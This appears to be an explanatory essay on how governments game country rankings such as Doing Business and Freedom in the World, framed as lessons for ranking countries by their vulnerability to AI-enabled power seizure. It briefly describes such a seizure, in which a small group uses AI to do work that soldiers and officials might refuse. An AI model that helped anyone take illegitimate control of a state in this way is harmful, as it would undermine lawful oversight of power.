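# How governments game and resist published country rankings, and what that means for ranking vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure

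## How country rankings are made and where governments can interfere

A country ranking is a published list that orders states by how well they do at something, such as curbing corruption, protecting civil liberties or making it easy to run a business. Most organisations that compile these lists want to change how governments behave. A government that dislikes its place can change its behaviour, but it can also try to change the ranking, which may well be easier.

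Most country rankings are fairly new. Cooley and Snyder (2015), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, counted about 95 ratings that the world's media cited, and found that over two-thirds of the ratings then in existence had started after 2001. Freedom House (2026), an American organisation that promotes democracy, dates its first yearly reviews of freedom to the 1950s. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, attribute the influence of rankings mainly to repetition, because countries are compared regularly and officials worry about their own reputation and their country's.

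Most country rankings are based on a composite index, which gives each country a single score. The ranking's producer, whoever compiles and publishes it, calculates the score by putting several indicators on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. A government games the ranking when it raises its score through steps that do little or nothing to improve the condition the score is meant to measure.

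Anyone who ranks countries by their vulnerability to an AI-enabled power seizure will face the same problem. In such a seizure, one person or a small group uses AI to take or keep control of a state outside its lawful limits, for instance by giving machines the work that soldiers and officials might refuse to do. Most existing rankings order countries by how they perform now, while a vulnerability ranking would order them by their exposure to an event that may not have happened yet. Evidence on how governments would respond to it has to come from long-running rankings, two of which are unusually well documented.

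### Doing Business and Freedom in the World

The World Bank, a development lender owned by its member governments, published 17 annual editions of Doing Business from 2003. According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a study by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, the aim was to measure the rules that small and medium-sized firms face from start-up to closure. The last edition gave each of 190 economies a rank and a score from 0 to 100. Ten areas counted towards the score: starting a business, construction permits, electricity, registering property, credit, protecting minority investors, taxes, foreign trade, enforcing contracts and insolvency. The Bank ended the series in 2021, after an inquiry into altered data.

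Freedom in the World is Freedom House's yearly assessment of political rights and civil liberties. Its 2026 edition covers 195 countries and 13 territories. Analysts score each on 25 questions worth 0 to 4 points, ten on political rights (40 points in all) and fifteen on civil liberties (60 points). Freedom House can subtract up to 4 points for forced demographic change. The two totals count equally in deciding whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so one of the 40 political rights points affects a country's status more than one of the 60 civil liberties points. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports a 3-point drop in the United States' score for 2025, one of the year's largest declines among Free countries, but the United States remained Free.

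### From the choice of indicators to the headline

A ranking's producer first decides what to count. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission, says this step can be quite subjective because there may be no single definitive set of indicators for a concept. It also lists political dispute over indicators and weights as a drawback of composite indicators. A government can interfere at this stage by pressing the producer to drop an indicator on which the country does badly or add one on which it does well.

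The next step is collecting data. For the last Doing Business report, World Bank staff sent questionnaires to more than 15,000 local experts, according to the *Doing Business 2020 data notes*. Most were professionals such as lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders, but some were government officials. The questions were about a standard imaginary firm in the country's largest business city, or in the two largest business cities for the 11 most populous economies. A government can coach or intimidate respondents, or it can improve only the procedures covered by the questionnaire, and only in the measured city. Such narrow reforms aren't always an attempt to game the ranking, since the Independent Evaluation Group found that reforms often began in the measured cities and frequently spread to other places later.

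Coding turns this material into values. Coders have to decide whether a new law contains the feature that earns a point, or whether a flawed election deserves a 2 or a 1. A government can interfere by contesting each of those decisions. The Bank received 121 queries from governments while it prepared the 2020 edition, held videoconferences with officials from 103 economies and met officials from 51 in person. Much of that contact must have been useful, because governments know their own laws and producers make mistakes, but corrections and lobbying arrive through the same channel.

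The producer then has to put days, fees and legal provisions on one scale. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2019* gives the formula:

score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

Here *y* is the country's value, and "best" and "worst" are benchmarks that the Bank fixed for five years at a time. For the number of procedures to get an electricity connection, the best value was 3 and the worst was 9, so a country that required 6 scored 50. The Bank averaged the indicators within each area, with equal weights in every area except credit, and then averaged the ten areas. A government can interfere at this stage by lobbying for different weights or a different formula, which can change its rank a great deal. Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 with one method and one set of countries. They concluded that Chile's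 official rank had swung because of changes in method, while its laws and policies had hardly changed.

Ranking itself is only sorting. What a government can do here is look for the cheapest points that would carry it past its neighbours.

Before a report is published, drafts circulate and someone approves them. A government that learns or guesses its result early can press the producer's leaders to revise, delay or drop the report.

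Once a ranking is published, investors and journalists quote it, voters hear about it, and some donors tie money to it. Cooley and Snyder describe how the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used up to 20 outside indicators to decide which countries qualified for help. After it included indicators from Freedom House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, both organisations reported a sharp rise in visits from national delegations that wanted to discuss and dispute their scores. At this last stage a government can advertise a good result, denounce a bad one or back a rival index, which is a ranking that a government or its allies create or sponsor to compete with one they dislike. Macedonia took a full-page advertisement in *The Economist*'s yearly forecasting issue to announce its rise in Doing Business, as Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009) report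 in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*. When the campaign group Transparency International moved China from 80th to 100th place on a corruption index in 2014, the Chinese foreign ministry told the group to examine its own objectivity.

### Law, practice and expert judgement

How easily a government can change its score on an indicator depends a good deal on the type of indicator. On-paper indicators record laws and rules, and in-practice indicators record what happens. Doing Business mixed the two. The Independent Evaluation Group calculated that 62.5% of the overall score's weight was on the time, cost, procedures and documents a firm needed to comply with the rules. Another 25.6% was on the presence of legal, regulatory or institutional features, and only 11.9% was on observed outputs or outcomes.

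The largest of these shares appears to measure practice, but much of it reflects how procedures work on paper. The Bank asked how long a procedure would take for a firm that knew exactly what the rules required and wasted no time. Real firms often lack that information or skip the procedure. The blog Conversable Economist notes that many companies also get around formal rules with bribes or political connections, which an indicator of formal rules does not capture. By contrast, Freedom House's analysts consider both law and practice but give practice more weight.

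Governments can undermine both on-paper and in-practice indicators. An on-paper indicator depends on what the law says, so anyone can check it against the statute book, but a government can also raise it by passing a law. An in-practice indicator is harder to raise this way, but it depends on someone's judgement of what happened, and a government can more easily call that judgement biased than a clause in a statute.

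An indicator is expert-coded when country specialists supply its values. All 25 questions in Freedom in the World are expert-coded. For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted reports and proposed scores, then defended them at regional meetings before Freedom House staff and a panel of advisers (28 advisers in all). The staff make the final decision. They start from the previous year's score and normally change it only when an event justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media. This makes it hard for a government to persuade Freedom House to raise its score in a year when little has changed, but it could also let an old misjudgement survive for a long time. Freedom House acknowledges that it cannot remove all subjectivity.

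Doing Business relied on experts more than its legal tables suggest. Its time estimates depended partly on respondents' opinions, and when respondents disagreed, the World Bank used the median.

### Score and rank

A country's score is its own value on the index, while its rank is its place among all the countries, so its rank can change when only other countries' scores do. Paul Romer gave an example in *Doing Business*, a note he wrote as the World Bank's chief economist. Chile's score improved between 2016 and 2017, but its rank got worse because other countries had improved as well.

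The difference between score and rank matters most where countries' scores are close. If ten hypothetical countries ranked 41st to 50th are all within two points of each other, and Country J gains one point while the other scores stay the same, it could rise several places.

| Country | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.0 | 41 | 62.0 | 41 |
| B | 61.8 | 42 | 61.8 | 42 |
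| C | 61.5 | 43 | 61.5 | 43 |
| D | 61.3 | 44 | 61.3 | 44 |
| E | 61.1 | 45 | 61.1 | 45 |
| F | 60.9 | 46 | 60.9 | 47 |
| G | 60.6 | 47 | 60.6 | 48 |
| H | 60.4 | 48 | 60.4 | 49 |
| I | 60.2 | 49 | 60.2 | 50 |
| J | 60.0 | 50 | 61.0 | 46 |

Country J gains one point on a 100-point scale and climbs four places. Countries F, G, H and I each fall one place, and their governments may have to explain a decline even though their scores did not drop.

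Real tables can be more crowded than this. In the World Bank's *Doing Business 2020*, the twelve economies from France in 32nd place to Bahrain in 43rd are within 0.8 points of each other. Ghana came 118th with 60.0 points, and one more point would have put it at about 108th. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that a difference of nearly one point changed China's rank by seven places in the 2018 edition.

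The Bank's formula also shows how a government could gain such a point. The credit area included an index of legal rights, which ran from 0 to 12 and made up 60% of the area's score. Each extra point on the index added 100/12 × 0.6, or 5 points, to the credit score and half a point to the overall score. A government could earn two more index points by amending its laws on collateral and bankruptcy, which would raise a country with Ghana's score by about ten places.

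India's rise in the World Bank's ranking set off an argument about what had caused it. The Center for Global Development held that the big change was in India's rank, since its score looked much the same with or without changes of method. It suspected that the addition of new countries to the sample explained much of the movement. An economist at the World Bank replied that the Bank had added only one country in four years, Somalia, and that India had earned its place through reforms. The Bank has the stronger argument about the sample, at least for those years, because Somalia ranked last and so didn't lower any other country's rank. But the reply doesn't address how close together countries' scores are, which allows a modest reform or a modest error to move a country many places.

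Høyland and colleagues tried to measure how much of a rank is noise. They treated each indicator as an imperfect signal of one underlying quality and estimated how far the signals disagreed. For Malaysia, whose investment agency had announced that it wanted a top-ten place in Doing Business, their 95% range ran from 14th to 60th out of 181. For Kyrgyzstan, it ran from 117th to 167th. These ranges are probably too wide if Doing Business measured ten separate things rather than one. Portugal, for example, scored 100 for foreign trade and 45 for credit in the 2019 edition, and that gap could reflect a real difference rather than noise. But a producer that combines ten areas into one rank is claiming that the combination is meaningful, and it should report how uncertain the rank is. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* advises producers to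 publish ranks and scores with confidence intervals, but the Bank's table for 2020 gave each economy a single rank and a score to one decimal place.

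## Whether rankings change what governments do

A rank can change a government's behaviour even when much of the rank is noise, as long as officials expect other people to take it seriously. This is the main idea of the social pressure theory. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) set out the theory and tested it on an American report about human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons later tested it on Doing Business with Rush Doshi. Both studies found that governments respond to rankings, though neither could fully separate the effect of the ranking from other influences.

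### The theory of social pressure

The process starts with a producer checking on countries regularly. Officials who know this may start to keep records and assign staff before any score exists. Kelley and Simmons liken this to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people in experiments to behave differently when they know someone is watching. The producer then turns its findings into a grade or rank and publicises it. Few people will read a long report on a country, but anyone can see from a list that a neighbour has done better.

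A poor ranking may prompt voters, companies and campaign groups to demand a change in policy. It may also embarrass ministers in front of colleagues and foreign counterparts, especially if they are personally responsible for what it measures. Investors may become more cautious, and donors may use the scores to decide who gets aid. Officials expect these reactions and often change policy before they happen. A government could therefore reform because of a ranking it thinks is worthless.

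Governments may also work to keep a good rank. Some leaders use a bad rank to overcome domestic opposition to reforms they already wanted. The ranking helps in those cases, but researchers comparing countries could easily credit it with the whole reform.

Kelley and Simmons expect a ranking to put more pressure on governments when its subject has moral weight, when a clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and when its producer has high standing. In their example, a competitiveness index from Switzerland would have more influence than a similar index from Russia. A new organisation that ranked countries by their vulnerability to an AI-enabled power seizure would have to build that standing before it could expect much response.

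### Governments that organised around Doing Business

Many senior officials talked as if Doing Business mattered a great deal. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries on the ranking. In half of those countries, someone in government, usually the head of state, had publicly committed to a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th. Vladimir Putin had set Russia the goal of climbing from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. The stories are about governments that cared about the ranking, so they don't show how many ignored it.

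There is better evidence in what governments did. By 2015, more than 50 states had reform committees that used Doing Business data, among them Rwanda, Mexico, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The World Bank described the data as "one input" into the committees' work. Doshi and colleagues compared these countries with the rest:

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 51 | 137 |
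| Reforms per year, 2007 to 2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Average change in rank, 2007 to 2014 | up 11 places | down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The last row comes from a regression that predicts a country's rank from its rank and reforms in the previous year. Countries with committees gained nearly twice as many places for each reform, which Doshi and colleagues take as a sign that these countries chose reforms with the ranking in mind. The change in rank was less dramatic when they used normalised ranks, with the committee countries rising 10 places and the others falling 5. Some of the countries that fell may simply have been overtaken.

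Countries with committees reformed more in these comparisons, but that doesn't show that the committees, or the ranking, were the reason. Governments chose whether to set up a committee, and those already keen on deregulation were probably more likely to do so. Doshi and colleagues found that the two groups had similar growth, income, political regimes, World Bank loans and starting ranks, which helps, but none of these measures how much a government wanted to reform. They also had no start dates for the committees, only a list of those that existed in 2015, after the period in which they counted reforms. They therefore couldn't check whether a country reformed faster once it had a committee. Some governments may have formed one only after years of successful reform.

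Help from foreign experts is another possible explanation for the rise in these countries' ranks. According to a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post, the American aid agency USAID paid for business reform projects in at least 9 of the 20 countries that the post listed. The projects cost more than $100 million between 2005 and 2019. In Kosovo, the consultancy Chemonics ran two of them, with a place in the top 40 of Doing Business as a core objective. The post names eight countries whose ranks rose considerably alongside such projects, and seven of them are also on the list of countries with committees. But USAID's projects aimed at a better rank, so the aid was itself partly a way that the ranking influenced governments.

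Narendra Modi became prime minister of India in 2014 and soon promised to bring the country into the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, a target he later raised to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1. It also agreed a 98-point plan with India's states and, with the Bank's help, ranked the states on how well they carried it out. Brookings' *How one country responded to disappointing Doing Business scores* recounts the government's disappointment with the 2015 results. Indian officials lobbied the Bank for a better score while the reforms continued.

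India later climbed 30 places in one year, and Modi used the rise to attack the opposition for having done nothing in office. Rahul Gandhi, his main opponent, replied that the government should ask Indians whether business had become any easier. Doshi and colleagues think that Modi would have pursued reforms anyway but took their content from the ranking. This claim is more modest than saying the ranking caused the reforms, and it has better evidence because the proposals matched the indicators so closely.

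In 2022, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reached a similar conclusion about other countries. It found that the rankings were "clearly motivational" and that many governments had created or strengthened agencies to pursue the reforms. In several countries, these agencies went on to broader reforms that Doing Business didn't measure. The evaluation isn't completely independent of the earlier research, because Kelley was one of its outside reviewers, but the evaluators did their own case studies of ten countries.

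### The start of full ranking in 2006

If publishing a ranking changes policy, reform should speed up when the ranking begins. This is hard to check for Doing Business because it began in stages. An academic paper had already ranked 85 countries on their rules for new firms, using data from 1999, when the World Bank put its first figures online in 2002. The Bank listed the best and worst performers in 2005 and ranked every country it covered in 2006.

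Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in 2006 in four measures of how hard it was to start a business: the minimum capital, the cost, the number of procedures and the number of days. They estimated that, from 2006 onwards, countries did better on all four than their own past values, economic conditions, political regime and World Bank loans would predict. However, starting a business had been getting easier for years, and the improvement might have been a continuation of that trend. When they allowed for a steady yearly trend, they still found a break in cost and procedures, but no clear break in capital or days.

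The two remaining effects are small. In the first year, the cost is about 5% lower and there are about 2% fewer procedures. Because each year's value in the model depends partly on the year before, the effects would eventually build up to about 15% and 9%. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level that most social scientists require, though both are at the looser 10% level.

Doshi and colleagues call this a hard test, because some governments had probably begun to respond before 2006 and others needed time to pass reforms, both of which would make a change in 2006 harder to detect. But the test could also make the ranking look more effective than it was. It treats every country as ranked from 2006, so there are no unranked countries for comparison. Anything else that made it cheaper to register a firm around the world after that date, such as the spread of online forms, would look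 like an effect of the ranking. Some governments may also have improved these measures to get aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that began work in 2004 and has included a Doing Business indicator on starting a business among its criteria.

### What investors made of a rank

Economists have found that countries with better Doing Business ranks attract more foreign investment, but investors may be responding to the good conditions that produced the rank rather than to the rank itself. To separate the two, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the rank while keeping the conditions the same.

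They recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States with more than five years in the industry. About three-quarters were portfolio managers, who buy and sell securities and so have less reason than a factory owner to worry about permits and paperwork. Everyone read about an unnamed emerging economy with India's figures of 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group saw only these facts. A second group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third read that it ranked 130th. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to recommend investing there, from 1 to 7.

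The group that saw a rank of 30th rated their willingness to invest 1.13 points higher on average than the group that saw 130th. The group that saw no rank also rated it higher than the group that saw 130th, by 0.98 points. Adjusting for the investors' experience, job and strategy reduced that gap to 0.59 points, which was significant only at the 10% level. Ratings did not clearly differ between the group that saw 30th and the group that saw no rank. In this experiment, a bad rank put investors off, but a good one did little to attract them. If investors behave the same way when making real decisions, a government near the bottom has good reason to want the ranking discontinued.

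The effect in real markets is probably smaller. The participants had only four other facts to go on, so the rank stood out much more than it normally would to an investor, and they had no money at risk. Doshi and colleagues say the experiment doesn't prove that a better rank brings in more investment. It does support one link in the theory, the belief among officials that investors take notice of rankings.

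### Grades for fighting human trafficking

The trafficking study has an advantage over the 2006 test because the trafficking report left out some countries for years, and those countries could serve as a comparison. The US State Department has published the Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. It covered 79 countries at first and nearly every country after 2009. The department puts each country in a tier based on its government's efforts against trafficking, with Tier 1 the best and Tier 3 the worst. In 2004 it added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3.

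Kelley and Simmons studied how soon countries made trafficking a crime. They counted only laws that covered both sex and labour trafficking, protected men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years. Fewer than 10% of countries had criminalised trafficking when the reports began, and about 70% had done so roughly a decade later. Using data from 2000 to 2011, Kelley and Simmons estimated the chance that a country without such a law would pass one in a given year. For countries in the report, the chance was 3.6 to 3.9 times as high as for countries outside it. It also varied with the grade:

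| Grade | Yearly chance of criminalising trafficking, as a multiple of the chance for countries outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 |

The big jump is between Tier 2 and the watch list, where the State Department draws its line between acceptable and unacceptable effort. Even countries in Tier 1 acted faster than countries outside the report, perhaps to protect their grade. A country's first fall to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of passing a law in the third year afterwards. There was no clear effect in the first year, which makes sense because changing a penal code takes a long time.

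Kelley and Simmons found few signs that the State Department had picked countries that were about to pass a law anyway, which would have undermined these results. A country was more likely to enter the report if it had a serious trafficking problem and good data, while its wealth, trade with the United States and American aid made no difference. Low grades went more often to corrupt and undemocratic governments, and countries with weak civil liberties were generally slower to criminalise trafficking. The main results also held when the analysis excluded European Union members, the first four years of reports, or the countries that were always in Tier 1 or always in Tier 3.

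The effect of being included in the report is still open to doubt because, until 2009, the department left out countries with fewer than about 100 known cases or too little reliable information. A government with hardly any known trafficking has less reason to pass a law against it. When Kelley and Simmons accounted for the severity of trafficking, the effect of inclusion remained large, but they didn't rely on this result because the analysis violated one of the statistical method's assumptions.

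The differences between grades are harder to explain away, because the countries with the worst grades were not the most likely to reform. But a low grade can bring more than public embarrassment. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report* notes that some American officials call the report a crucial tool of diplomatic engagement, and American diplomats probably also press governments with low grades in private. The grades can also depend on the laws they are supposed to influence. The State Department apparently moved Jordan down to the watch list to speed up a long-stalled law. Critics say politics distorts some grades too. Kelley and Simmons write that their statistics can't definitively establish causality, and they measured whether countries passed laws, which is easier than enforcing them.

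Kelley's team later reran the 2015 models in different software for her book on the trafficking report. They reproduced the results before extending them, according to Scorecard Diplomacy's *Additional analysis*. This makes a computing error unlikely, but the rerun used the original study's data and design, so it has the same weaknesses.

### Rankings without money behind them

A ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure would probably start with no aid or sanctions attached, so it matters whether rankings work without them. The trafficking report is an imperfect test because the United States has tied some aid to its grades since 2004, although waivers and existing sanctions have meant that countries rarely lost any. Kelley and Simmons tried to separate the effect of the report from the effect of aid. Aid had little effect on countries outside the report. Among countries that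 received no American aid, those in the report were still about 2.2 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in a given year, although the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Countries that criminalised trafficking didn't get more aid afterwards.

Aid may have increased the effect of the grades. An earlier version of the study, *From Scrutiny to Shame* (2012), found that aid increased the effect of a bad grade. In the published version, the evidence that aid increased the effect of being in the report fell just short of significance at the 10% level. Most likely, a grade has some effect on its own and a larger one when money is at stake.

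Doing Business is a similar case. The United Kingdom, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all had reform committees, although none of them needed development aid. They wanted investment, and Doing Business was about the conditions that investors face. Investors might not care about a country's vulnerability to a power seizure until they saw it as a risk to their assets. A ranking of that vulnerability would therefore have to rely more on voters and on officials' concern for their reputations.

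There is less evidence about those audiences. In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that their country ranked 130th in Doing Business and varied what they said about China's rank. People who heard that China ranked high attached more importance to India's rank and gave higher priority to improving the business climate. This fits the theory, but Indians already watch China closely as a rival, and the experiment measured opinions without testing whether anyone would vote differently. Parks and Masaki surveyed 1,788 officials for *When Do Global Performance Assessments Influence Policy Behavior* because they saw little systematic evidence on when assessments lead governments to change policy.

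## How a score can rise while the thing it measures does not

Kelley and Simmons counted laws against trafficking, and Doshi and colleagues counted reforms that the World Bank had recorded. Neither count shows whether traffickers found fewer victims or firms got permits sooner, so a government could raise both without achieving either result.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England adviser, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea applies to any target. Before anyone ranked countries on how fast they registered firms, fast registration was probably a fair sign of a competent administration. Once governments knew that registration counted, they could speed it up without improving the rest of the administration.

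A government can raise its score without a matching improvement in the condition being measured in four ways. It can pass laws it doesn't apply, reform only the cities or procedures that the ranking's producer samples, supply false or coached data, or shift effort from unmeasured areas to measured ones. Of these, only supplying false data necessarily involves lying.

### Laws that officials don't apply

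Two World Bank datasets show how much law and practice can differ. Doing Business recorded how long a procedure should take under the rules, while the Bank's Enterprise Surveys recorded how long managers said it had actually taken. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010), in *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, compared the two for operating permits, construction permits and imports in over 100 countries.

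Most firms were much faster than the law implied. The median legal time for a construction permit was 210 days, while firms reported 59 days on average. Times also varied widely among firms in the same country. Doing Business put the time to start a business in Ecuador at 65 days. Of the 265 Ecuadorian firms that reported getting an operating licence, the fastest tenth took about a day and the slowest tenth took 60 days or more.

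Stricter rules seemed to cause long delays for only some firms. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared countries where the legal time for a construction permit was 77 days with countries where it was 601. The predicted wait in the stricter countries was 2.7 days longer for a firm that got its permit faster than three-quarters of the others, and 130 days longer for a firm slower than nine-tenths of the others. If these differences are any guide, a government could raise its score by cutting more than 500 days from its legal requirements, yet save a favoured firm less than three days.

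The comparison over time is the most relevant to gaming. In countries with more than one Enterprise Survey, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found little connection between changes in the legal time and changes in the waits firms reported. When the legal time fell, firms were as likely to report longer waits as shorter ones.

*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) argues that many firms don't follow the rules at all, and that strict rules in a weak state create room for "deals" through connections, bribes or hired fixers. *Deals Versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that the legal measures were virtually uncorrelated with firms' experience in Africa, and that the gap between the two was wider where the formal rules were more burdensome.

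*Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of India, where a construction permit took about 180 days by law in 2014, but firms that got one reported an average of 33 days. Individual answers ran from 1 day to 365. Across 136 surveys, the countries with the most permits in under 15 days included Malaysia, which has a capable state, and Sudan, which does not. Among the weakest states, those with stricter rules had more quick permits, probably because more firms bought their way round the rules. Simplifying the law in such a state might persuade firms to comply again, which would be a gain even if the average wait did not fall.

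These comparisons have weaknesses. Ideas for India's *Doing Business in India* points out that managers may misremember how long a permit took. The surveys also leave out people who gave up before opening a firm, and some firms may have needed a simpler permit than the one in the Doing Business questionnaire. The Independent Evaluation Group found that Doing Business and the Enterprise Surveys ranked reform priorities fairly similarly where they covered the same subjects, although it agreed that the indicators did not capture the conditions firms faced. A gap between law and practice also doesn't prove that a government passed the law for show, since the gap exists in countries that never cared about their rank. The comparisons do show that a new law is poor evidence of a change in practice, which would be as true of a law restricting the army's use of AI as of a building code.

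Officials can expect too much of a new law, as they seem to have done with Georgia's bankruptcy law. According to Parks and Masaki, Simeon Djankov, who created Doing Business, and Kakha Bendukidze, Georgia's minister for reform, drafted it together in 2007. In its next report, the World Bank predicted that liquidating a firm would take six months instead of three and a half years, which would put Georgia among the ten fastest countries. Six years later, Georgia ranked 88th for insolvency. That rank also depended on how much creditors could expect to recover, so it isn't directly comparable with a prediction about speed. Still, the law evidently wasn't enough to bring Georgia near the top, and an indicator based only on the law's text would not have shown this.

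### Reforms that stop at the sample

Doing Business covered only Mumbai and Delhi in India, so a government could raise the score of a country of more than a billion people by changing the rules in two cities. But the Independent Evaluation Group found that such reforms often spread beyond the cities measured. The evidence is stronger that governments concentrated on the measured procedures, and Georgia is the best-known case.

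Mikheil Saakashvili's government, which came to power in Georgia after the 2003 Rose Revolution, made the Doing Business ranking a national priority. Georgia rose from 100th in the report published in 2005 to 18th in the one published in 2007, two places ahead of Germany. The government then advertised in *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* and on CNN with the slogan "And the winner is: GEORGIA". *Assembling International Competitiveness* (Schueth, 2011), an ethnographic study of the campaign, found that the Georgian government, USAID and the Doing Business team had all worked to raise Georgia's rank. It concluded that a government could use the ranking to hide business problems that the ranking's method overlooked.

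ESI's *Pumpkins, outliers and the Doing Business illusion*, a 2014 newsletter from the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, compares Georgia's and Germany's ranks in the report published in 2013:

| Area | Georgia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Registering property | 1 | 81 |
| Construction permits | 2 | 12 |
| Credit | 3 | 28 |
| Starting a business | 8 | 111 |
| Protecting investors | 16 | 98 |
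| Taxes | 29 | 89 |
| Enforcing contracts | 33 | 5 |
| Foreign trade | 43 | 14 |
| Electricity | 54 | 3 |
| Insolvency | 88 | 13 |
| Overall | 8 | 21 |

Georgia was ahead of Germany in six of the ten areas, so ESI is a little unfair when it attributes Georgia's lead to exceptionally high scores on a few indicators and says the table shows how easily a government can game the ranking. But a determined government can improve most of those six areas by rewriting rules and merging offices. Germany was ahead in areas that depend on working courts, power lines and ports, which take much longer to build. Because the areas had equal weight, Georgia's 103-place lead in starting a business more than made up for its 51-place deficit in electricity.

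The World Bank changed the method in 2014 and 2015, partly in response to criticism, and added measures of quality such as the reliability of the electricity supply. It also revised the trade indicator to match what Georgia traded. Georgia fell to 78th on trade and 24th overall. ISET's *Less Bureaucracy Is Good, But Not Good Enough!* (2015), a post from an economics institute in Tbilisi, attributes the fall entirely to the new method. When the Bank recalculated older results using the new method, Georgia's 9th place in the 2013 edition became 23rd, according to The Messenger, a Georgian newspaper.

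Georgia's reforms were still real. Saakashvili's government dismissed 15,000 police officers notorious for corruption, which earned no points in Doing Business. It also cut the number of activities that needed a licence from 909 to 159. According to USAID, tax revenue rose from 19.7% of GDP in 2004 to 25.2% in 2011. CMI, a Norwegian research institute, cites a 2011 survey in which only 1% of respondents said that people usually or always had to pay bribes for official documents. USAID also says Georgia cut the time to clear imports and exports from more than seven weeks to about ten days, but that figure comes from Doing Business, so it can't confirm the ranking. The growth of a regional trade in used cars is better evidence of faster customs, because dealers were unlikely to bring cars through Georgia if they got stuck at the border. *Creating a Business-Friendly Climate* estimates that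 this trade created tens of thousands of jobs.

Georgia's results were weaker outside the measured areas. It had made its bureaucracy much better, but advertised the result as if its whole economy had overtaken Germany's. BTI (2012), a country report from the Bertelsmann Foundation's Transformation Index, notes that Georgia offered foreign investors much better conditions but still struggled to attract lasting investment and develop its exports. The OECD later praised Georgia for removing most legal barriers to foreign investment, but said it still had to improve its infrastructure and its workers' skills.

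Georgia climbed again under the new method and reached 7th in the 2020 edition. Its economy ministry still advertised that rank in *Georgia in International Ratings* (2026), five years after the Bank ended the series. The rank alone does not show whether the second climb came from better courts and electricity or from officials learning the new questionnaire.

### False and coached data

Researchers can look for false growth figures by comparing official GDP with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments can hardly manipulate. Light and GDP normally rise together because richer places use more light. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) found that the same increase in light comes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. The difference remained when he accounted for many other features of the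 countries.

Martinez studied 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A summary of the study by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government that reports 2.7% growth when the true rate is 2%. If it did this every year over the study period, it would report that its economy had grown by 75% when it had really grown by 52%.

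The pattern of the exaggeration makes it less likely that light and output are just related differently in autocracies, for example because they have different industries. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies don't seem to inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, where the other country keeps records too. The excess is in public investment and government consumption. An earlier draft by Martinez (2017) reports that it is larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country loses its eligibility for foreign aid. Different industries would not explain an increase before elections. The 35% is less certain than the pattern, because the link between light and GDP varies widely between countries, and estimates that let the link differ by country show markedly less manipulation.

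The same comparison works for ranks. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) subtracts a city's rank by reported GDP from its rank by night light. A city ranked 40th by light and 25th by reported GDP would score 15, a sign of possible exaggeration. Cities exaggerated less where social media carried articles with specific GDP figures. Articles without figures showed no such link. This is only a correlation, but it fits Martinez's finding that officials are more careful with numbers that other people can check.

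Coached data is harder to identify, because governments often have good reason to correct a producer. Georgian officials collected their own figures on the burden of regulation with USAID's help, and the World Bank also asked several Georgian agencies to contribute to Doing Business every year. The contractor on USAID's project reported in 2007 that the method had so impressed the Bank that it accepted the new data, which would improve Georgia's standing. Parks and Masaki stress that they don't allege fraud, and the data may well have been more accurate than what it replaced. But the people who supplied it were trying to improve Georgia's rank, and a producer that relies on such data needs someone with no stake in the result to check it.

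### Effort moved from what nobody counts

A government can also raise a score with true figures and laws it enforces, and still do harm by neglecting something else. Schools are the standard example. Research by Fuller and Ladd found that after an American law made schools accountable for test results in certain grades, elementary schools moved better teachers into those grades from the grades that didn't count.

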